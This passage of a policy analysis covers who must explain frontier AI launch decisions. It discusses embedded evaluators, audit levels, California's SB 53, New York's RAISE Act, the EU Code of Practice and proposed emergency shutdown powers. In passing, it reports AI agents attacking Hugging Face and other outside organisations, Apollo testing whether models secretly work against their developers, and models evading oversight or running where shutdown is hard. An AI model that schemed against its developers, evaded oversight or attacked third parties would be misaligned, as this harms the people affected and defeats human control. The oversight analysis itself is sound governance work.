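Therefore, if the external auditor finds that monitoring has failed, the committee learns of it and has to get the monitoring fixed. The accord doesn't require the committee to explain to the auditor why it accepted a risk, and it gives the auditor no other recourse if the committee does nothing. The National Law Review points out that the accord also doesn't specify how the committee should operate or what it must do about a serious finding.

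At OpenAI, the natural candidate for this committee is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Its members would get better information and a clearer duty to act on it, but the role would not expose them to questions from outsiders. A less senior officer might be more likely to face such questions. For example, an auditor checking whether release controls were "operating as intended" could reasonably ask Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer how he applied them last time.

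The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no supervising agency, and companies need not publish the audits. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring contrasts this light approach with the growing calls for regulation. The signatories did accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

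The accord also does not define an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality, and that a firm might review controls it had helped design. She runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who may provide it, but the accord's text does leave the gap she describes.

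Even so, the accord has probably had some effect. When OpenAI announced its outside assessors in November, it linked them to the promise it had made at the White House.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months, with some of an employee's access. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI used the phrase "editorial independence".

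In negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters investigation carried in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies still wanted strict editorial control as of 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

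On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) give Anthropic's terms. NPR's reporting in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* give OpenAI's terms.

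| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR employees | Apollo Research (a team of six for four months), METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Company hardware, office space, and internal systems roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams | Depends on the task; can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models |
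| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, according to one critic |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, apart from the excluded categories | Apollo may talk to pre-approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Publishing | No company veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can dispute them publicly | OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

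METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators take on narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic announced Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, before settling what Faculty would be able to see.

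OpenAI gave each of its assessors a technical task. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR's task is to carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will check four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that hard testing does not bring it out, that it has not happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

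A safety director would need the answers to these questions, but no assessor's announced task is to find out whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) gave good advice or why leadership accepted it.

Apollo also works under a restriction that would make such an inquiry harder. It cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can often establish a claim about a model by running more tests, but it can't use tests to establish what happened in a meeting. If an engineer told Apollo that an executive had dismissed a warning, Apollo would need a document or OpenAI's confirmation, which OpenAI would be reluctant to give. The rule does have a fair purpose, since it stops an assessor from publishing rumors as fact. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits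 its conclusions.

Anthropic's terms are broader and let METR publish its views on incidents and the company's practices as well as on the level of risk. The way Anthropic approves a launch is presumably one of those practices. METR's staff could hear from engineers who disagreed with a release and then write about it. METR can criticise a decision, but that doesn't oblige Jared Kaplan, or whoever now holds the officer's job, to explain it. The exception for legally privileged material could also matter more here than in a study of a model, because companies often ask their lawyers about difficult launches.

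Critics think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack. thezvi was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily set up the programme with credible partners, but agreed that it fell short of the pledge. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list.

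Anthropic compares its evaluators to the bank examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot end the arrangement if it dislikes their questions.

It is too early to judge either programme by its results. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes the two reviews of Anthropic's August report, but none specifically about a launch decision. OpenAI's assessors had barely started.

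### Audits that would reach the decision

The fullest proposal for auditing these companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), includes "safety decision-making processes" among the things to audit, because the way a company is run can cause harm even when each model passes its tests. Independent experts would verify developers' claims about safety and security, and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. They would get governance records and interviews with staff, in proportion to the scope of the audit. An auditor could then read the minutes of a meeting and ask the director about them.

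Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and the conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less of what the company says on trust, and looks at risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 involve still fewer assumptions and a wider view of the company's systems and processes, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. They treat AAL-3 and AAL-4 as research goals because nobody can yet carry out audits at those levels.

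An auditor would probably first examine a safety director's decisions at AAL-2, where the audit begins to cover the whole company. But the auditor would still depend partly on the company's own records. If the director and her colleagues had left their doubts about three odd test results out of the file, the auditor might conclude that she had been careful. Only an AAL-4 audit is meant to rule out this kind of omission.

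Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture periodically, with extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents. A director's decision about a release is partly a governance matter and partly tied to the release itself, so if the extra review covered only the model, she might not hear from an auditor for months. They also expect boards, executives and in some cases regulators to receive the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. A director might therefore have to justify her decision without the public ever reading her answer.

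Several of the paper's contributors work at organisations that already assess AI companies or might do so, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. They know this kind of assessment well, and their organisations would get more work if developers adopted the scheme.

Internal audit is a more modest option. In the design that Gomez and colleagues published in December 2025, a chief audit executive proposes an audit plan, the board approves it, and the audit team reports its findings to the board. The team may consist of employees, outside contractors or both. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining a chief employed by the company with outside specialists, because employees can handle the most sensitive material and outsiders make the findings more credible.

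An audit of this kind could examine how the SAG or the Responsible Scaling Officer reached a decision, and the auditor would report to people above them. It works less well for a board committee. An auditor examining whether the SSC should have stopped a release would report to the SSC itself or to its colleagues on the board, even if the auditor came from an outside firm.

How often the audits take place also matters. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. An annual audit would cover about three launches, some of them long past, and people's memories of specific decisions would have faded. Gomez and colleagues also consider quarterly, continuous and ad hoc audits, which would catch decisions sooner but take up more of the safety team's time.

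The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which many frontier developers have signed, goes part of the way towards this arrangement. It requires signatories to make someone responsible for checking that their risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent. Companies may choose either an insider or an outsider to do the checking.

### Do the new audit laws go further?

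California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills about AI auditing on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems against safety standards. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. The state's Government Operations Agency will direct it from 1 January 2027. The framework will include requirements for the verifiers' expertise, methods and independence, and working groups to help identify safety standards. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill called the verifiers "super-auditors" because they would be able to judge whether a system goes beyond minimum legal compliance.

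AB 1405 sets up a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. In the 2025 version that the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025) analysed, the minimum standards applied to AI audits carried out under any state law. These rules may make it harder for an auditor with a conflict of interest to work in California, but they have little effect on a developer that never hires an auditor.

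As officials and reporters describe them, neither California law requires a developer to undergo an audit or an auditor to question the people who approved a release. A verifier could decide to examine how a company makes its decisions, but a developer that found this intrusive could choose a different verifier or do without one.

Other governments are trying versions of the same idea. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, and a developer with their certificate gets some help in court if someone sues. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 but not yet law, would go furthest. It would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. These verifiers would probably have to examine who approves launches and on what grounds.

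### Who picks the auditor?

Under the leading proposals for private verification, the developer usually chooses and pays the verifier. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that verifiers would then have a financial reason to be lenient with their customers. If several verifiers compete, a strict one could lose business to a more lenient one. This conflict of interest is probably worse when the auditor reviews a decision, because the executives who sign the contract may be the people whose judgement is in question.

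The Institute would rather make developers buy liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by getting it wrong. An insurer would have good reason to ask who can stop a launch and whether they ever do. But insurers mainly care about losses they would have to pay, and the worst accidents these companies warn about would cause losses larger than any policy would cover.

Outside evaluators would still depend on AI companies even if the companies stopped paying them. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so no single developer can easily cut off its funding. But it still needs the companies to give it access, and they let it use their models for free. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes one person as saying of the companies that "you have to stay on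 their good side". The same person blamed this dependence for short testing windows and limited access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

After METR and Redwood investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, they said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders again had shaped their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report, though they stood by their findings. Auditors can feel this pressure even when the developer makes no threats, and one who hopes to return next year may be especially reluctant to name the person who made a bad decision.

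More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard contracts and wait for a period before moving between jobs at an auditor and a developer. They also want an oversight body, modelled on the one that inspects American accounting firms, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

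Government could also choose the auditor. The National Law Review contrasts an evaluator hired by the company with one appointed by a public agency, though it accepts that a company-hired evaluator can do a meaningful review. If a state assigned auditors and paid them from a fee on developers, no developer could dismiss an auditor for asking a director hard questions. But the state might choose badly, or send auditors who did not understand the director's answers.

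Gillian Hadfield, who developed the idea of licensed private regulators, and Dean Ball, who has argued for a version of it, think legislators and agencies understand frontier AI systems less well than the companies do. Rules written in advance go out of date, whereas private verifiers, who are closer to the technology and have to compete for work, can update their standards. This argument is strong for testing a model but weaker for questioning a director. An auditor needs expertise to judge whether three odd hacking results were a warning, but anyone who has investigated a company can ask why the director did not wait nine days for the remaining tests.

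Developers also raise confidentiality. Anthropic says some of what evaluators see would help criminals or competitors, so it offers them deep access on the condition that their published conclusions leave that information out. The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

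Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. But one person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that the details a company most wants to protect may be the ones an evaluator needs to explain a risk. A decision should be somewhat easier to write about than a model, because an auditor can report that a director approved a launch with fourteen tests missing, and give her reasons, without revealing how the model works.

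## Must they be justified to regulators and attorneys general?

A developer can't dismiss an attorney general or the European Commission the way it can stop inviting an auditor whose questions it dislikes. By early December 2026, several governments could make frontier developers hand over safety frameworks, incident reports and other documents, and some could seek or impose fines. Nearly all of these duties fall on the company, so the safety director who approved a launch may never have to speak to the authorities.

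The rules differ in who has to explain, what they have to disclose, whether the duty falls on the company or on a named person, and what happens if they don't comply. European Union law comes closest to requiring reasons for a launch, and California's charity law comes closest to placing the duty on an individual.

### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments from OpenAI when it restructured in October 2025. Delaware's Kathy Jennings represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated in her state, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. California's Rob Bonta supervises charities that do business or hold assets in his state. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed by Bonta's office and OpenAI, is the more detailed public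 text of these commitments.

The memorandum requires senior staff of the commercial company to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available twice a year. It does not require the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to attend. OpenAI helps set the agenda and must supply timely information about its operations and its progress towards its mission. Bonta's staff could ask about a particular launch and would presumably get an answer, but it might come from an executive describing a decision the SSC had made. As Not For Private Gain points out, nothing about the timing or content of these meetings is public.

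The Foundation must also give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the special shares through which it controls the company, or a move of either headquarters out of California. It must tell him in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority, though with no fixed notice period. OpenAI also has to send him the contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. His office should therefore know whether the committee must approve a launch beforehand, which outsiders still can't tell.

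The California Attorney General can demand facts and hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but the memorandum limits both rights to transactions that require 21 days' notice. Model releases are not among these transactions, so if a director approved a launch with fourteen hacking tests unfinished, these clauses would not entitle the Attorney General's office to see her file.

The commercial company is supposed to publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain had found none in early September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. The memorandum does not require the report to mention the SSC, but Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in it when the committee had required safeguards or delayed a model, how the committee learned of safety incidents, and whether it was involved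 in the decisions that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

#### Does the committee have to give reasons?

The California memorandum does not require the SSC to give anyone its reasons for stopping a model or allowing its release, and Delaware's published list of commitments includes no such duty. This gap is odd because the rule that only OpenAI's mission may count in safety decisions governs the members' reasons. A committee would break the rule if it approved a model because its members were thinking about revenue, even if another committee could approve the same model on the same evidence without breaking it. An outsider can't check this without knowing what the members considered, and the memorandum does not require them to write it down.

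There is some reason to worry about their motives. The Foundation holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the value of the company's shares rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that this could bias the committee's judgement about releases. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in keeping their duties separate, but the commercial company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give that training.

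Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release. That power comes mainly from charity law, under which the Foundation's directors owe duties to its mission and to the public. Bonta kept his existing powers when he signed the memorandum. One statute it cites, section 12588 of California's Government Code, lets him investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes and order trustees, agents or other people to appear and give information under oath. He could therefore probably summon the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, and ask why he allowed a model's release. There is no public sign that Bonta has done so.

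This route exists because the SSC belongs to a nonprofit. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer works for a for-profit company, so an attorney general would need another legal basis to ask for the officer's reasons.

The memorandum sets no fines. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", but suing is a drastic way to find out why a committee approved a model. Not For Private Gain expects the regular meetings and specific promises to make oversight more active than before the restructuring. It also expects that oversight to cover less, because the nonprofit now controls less of the business. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence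 that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

### How SB 53 turns a company's promises into law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers every large frontier developer, not just OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). SB 53 does not require outside audits, unlike an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed.

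Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's lawmakers, says the framework must describe governance structures, among other things. A company could probably meet that requirement by explaining that one group advises on a model's risks and the chief executive decides. The law doesn't require the company to name these people, protect them from dismissal or publish their reasons for a particular decision.

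Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If a threat is imminent, they have 24 hours to tell law enforcement, according to the California Assembly (2025). Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The California Legislature exempted both kinds of document from public records requests. A safety director's reasoning might appear in one of them, but outsiders would have no right to read it.

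Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that SB 53 sets a high bar for what counts as a reportable incident. In September 2026 Newsom asked officials how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the recent attacks by AI agents. His request suggests that the law does not clearly cover them.

#### Breaking your own framework

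The legislature required each large AI developer to write its own framework, publish it and, as the California State Assembly notes, comply with it. The law does not list tests for AI models. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a developer that breaks its own rules.

Suppose the company that plans to launch on Thursday has a framework requiring it to complete all forty hacking tests before release. If the safety director approves the launch after twenty-six, the company has broken its framework, and the attorney general can sue without proving that the model hurt anyone. If the framework instead promised only "appropriate testing", the attorney general would have to argue that twenty-six tests were not appropriate, and might well lose. The company would pay any penalty in either case, although a director whose approval cost it $1 million would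 presumably have to explain herself to the board.

A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. It may also change its framework without asking permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification for any material change within 30 days.

Critics think OpenAI did something similar in May 2026, when it published the Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's and the EU's rules. Not For Private Gain compared it with the older Preparedness Framework and found that it omits several promises as well as the Safety Advisory Group's role. The older document requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical threshold and to have third parties test its models and safeguards. Under the newer one, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. The newer document also applies largely to released models, while the older one covers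 models in use inside the company. On this reading, OpenAI could break any of these older promises without breaching the framework that SB 53 enforces.

The critics are probably right that the narrower document reduces OpenAI's exposure, but it doesn't eliminate that exposure. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risks from internal use, including risks from models that get around oversight. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If OpenAI told the public that it was following the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it, the attorney general might have a case under that rule. He would have a weaker case if OpenAI quietly failed to consult the Safety Advisory Group.

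Some critics have claimed that OpenAI violated California's AI safety laws when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model in February 2026, three months before it published the narrower framework. No public evidence shows that this accusation led OpenAI to narrow the framework.

#### Protection for people who speak up

SB 53 does more to let safety staff talk to regulators than to require them to. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. This group seems to include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

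This part of the law doesn't clearly protect a board member who isn't an employee. It also doesn't clearly protect contractors and former employees, whom Newsom's advisers want to add, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Former employees may have the most to tell a regulator, since they can no longer be fired.

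### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It broadly resembles SB 53, and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The attorney general can seek penalties from the company of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

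The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required each developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, which has no such requirement. Even the original wording would have given regulators someone to contact without obliging that person to defend a decision.

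### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. A company may refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did that summer, but then has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter agree to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The first is overseeing the company's risk management, which a board committee or another suitable independent body can do. The others are managing the risks, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and providing assurance that the process works. The company must give everyone with these responsibilities suitable staff,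 money, information and computing power. If OpenAI relied on the SSC for oversight, European officials could reasonably ask how a committee with no visible staff met that requirement.

The Code is less demanding on independence. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include sufficient independence for staff who assess risks, as well as open challenge of decisions. It does not set a fixed term for these staff or limit who may dismiss them.

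The Code has stricter requirements for giving reasons than anything in California or New York. For each model it covers, a company must send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the remaining risks and describes how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. For the Thursday launch, the company would have to defend accepting the risk with fourteen hacking tests unfinished and explain how it reached that decision. It would be hard to do this honestly without including the director's own reasoning. But the company writes the report and could describe a disputed decision as a smooth process.

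The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

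Under the Act, the Commission sends requests for information to the provider, and authorised lawyers may reply on its behalf. The provider remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading. This gives it a strong reason to find out what its safety director thought, even if the Commission never meets her.

### Proposals in Sacramento and Washington

Several pending proposals would let a government itself stop a model. The table shows where three of them stood in early December 2026, according to officials, lawyers and reporters.

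| | California's recommendations | The FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Newsom's administration has drafted a bill; legislators return on 7 December | Introduced in the House in July; not law | Privately circulated; Anthropic has promised changes |
| Outside checks | Licensed verifiers would send unredacted findings to the state | Licensed verifiers would review developers | Registered evaluators would review developers, which could pay them |
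| Who could stop a model | State officials, at once, with court review afterwards | Federal officials would have an emergency shutdown power | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Effect on state laws | Would strengthen California's | Would replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules | Would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Named company officer who must answer | None reported | None reported | None reported |

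#### California's emergency power

The California plan, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out of an executive order Newsom issued in September after AI agents attacked outside organisations. State officials wrote it with advice from four experts, including Gillian Hadfield, and it adopts her idea of licensed private regulators. The state would set baseline standards, and independent verifiers would test models throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. That would give the state some authority over training, where even the SSC's power is uncertain.

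Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. In an emergency, state officials could order a model to stop if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying a report by Anadolu Agency, explains that the order would take effect immediately and that the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed. After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate what had happened.

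A safety director would probably have to account for her decision in that investigation. The state would step in only if the company couldn't or wouldn't contain the model, and investigators could hardly explain that failure without finding out who had decided what. They could also compare the company's plans with what happened. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, developers would prepare procedures with cloud providers for halting training and disabling agents, and independent specialists would test those procedures regularly. The plan's drafters concede that a model already running on independent outside servers would be hard to shut down.

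None of this is law yet. Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom announced the draft bill on 23 November and wanted lawmakers to pass it before he leaves office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he intends to work with the legislature to turn the recommendations into law, so the plan could still pass if lawmakers miss that deadline.

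#### The FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act began as part of a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to company records, systems and staff. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) put the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. Auditors could question a safety director directly, and a company that kept her from them would risk that penalty.

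The sponsors revised the draft and introduced the FRONTIER Act as a separate bill on 23 July. It would hold developers and their verifiers to one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fell short. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model of verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix gaps without waiting until a catastrophe is imminent.

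Its prospects are uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December on a combined package. Democrats have since won majorities in both houses of Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill not passed by the time the new Congress begins in January will have to start again.

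#### Anthropic's limits on stop orders

Anthropic's draft, which Politico obtained in October, sets fairly demanding transparency rules but would make it hard for the government to block a model. The government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading labs have recently disclosed caused that much harm.

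Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could act. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues this would make it extremely hard to stop a reckless company. By his account, the Commerce Secretary would personally have to approve a detailed case for halting a training run. The government would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work, and the judge would give no weight to its expertise. An order would expire after 45 days, and officials would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

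An Anthropic spokesperson defended the measure to AFP, saying it would give the federal government "the ability to block or deter dangerous deployments", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The company also has reason to fear a government that can act without constraint, since the Trump administration barred it from Pentagon contracts in February 2026 and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

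Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks this history might justify some limits. In comments collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns but better on auditors' access to information. thezvi thought Anthropic was sacrificing safety to protect its business. Wiblin accepts that officials might abuse a broad power but would respond by spreading it more widely, for example by letting state attorneys general petition the same court. That seems better protection against a hostile president than a single gatekeeper whom the president appoints.

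Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft bill would override state rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and incident reports, which make up much of SB 53. The bill also lists states' power to halt a model as something it would pre-empt, though a drafting error seems to leave that clause without effect. Anthropic has promised to rewrite this part, but by Wiblin's account it had offered only to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate whether developers have an emergency shutdown mechanism.

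The emergency powers in California's plan and Anthropic's draft would have little effect on an ordinary launch decision. Three unexplained hacking results on the Tuesday before the launch would not prove an imminent catastrophe, so officials would have no grounds to intervene and the director's decision would stand. The mandatory testing in California's plan could matter more, because a verifier might notice the unfinished tests and tell the state. Under Anthropic's draft, the only official with a personal duty to approve something is the Commerce Secretary, who works for the government. No one at the company would have to sign an equivalent statement that a model was safe to release.

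### How independent are the regulators?

Caputo asks who appoints a safety official, who can dismiss them and whom they report to. The same questions apply to regulators, and the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models does badly on them. The unit, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Unlike the European Commission, it cannot fine a developer.

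In April 2026, the White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his appointment. His replacement left after a few months. By November the head of the centre's parent institute was filling in as director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

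Its reporting line has also moved closer to the president. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. On 8 November the Associated Press cited two former officials who said that the centre's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff would alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that closer ties to Trump might bring it more attention and money. A White House official told The Information that the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

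Until June, the public could check some of the centre's work. Cairncross and other officials then told it to stop publishing assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. OpenAI was among the companies that argued for preserving the centre's role. The centre has good security reasons to withhold some findings about hacking or biological weapons, but if it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether a mild assessment reflects a safe model or pressure from officials.

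The June draft behind the federal FRONTIER Act would have put the centre in charge of oversight and given it $300 million over three years. The money would pay for people able to question a safety director properly, but they would also need some protection from dismissal. Congress might struggle to provide it, given the courts' hostility to independent agencies. Without that protection, a director who told the centre frankly about her doubts couldn't be sure whether officials would use her account to judge the model or to retaliate against her company.

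Bonta and Jennings are more independent in one respect, because voters elect them and no governor or president can dismiss them. But they have other interests to consider. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI brings the state thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefit, and the company's first commitment in the memorandum is to keep its headquarters in California. Bonta's office therefore has to question OpenAI about safety after bargaining with it over jobs.

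## Can a court make a safety director explain a decision?

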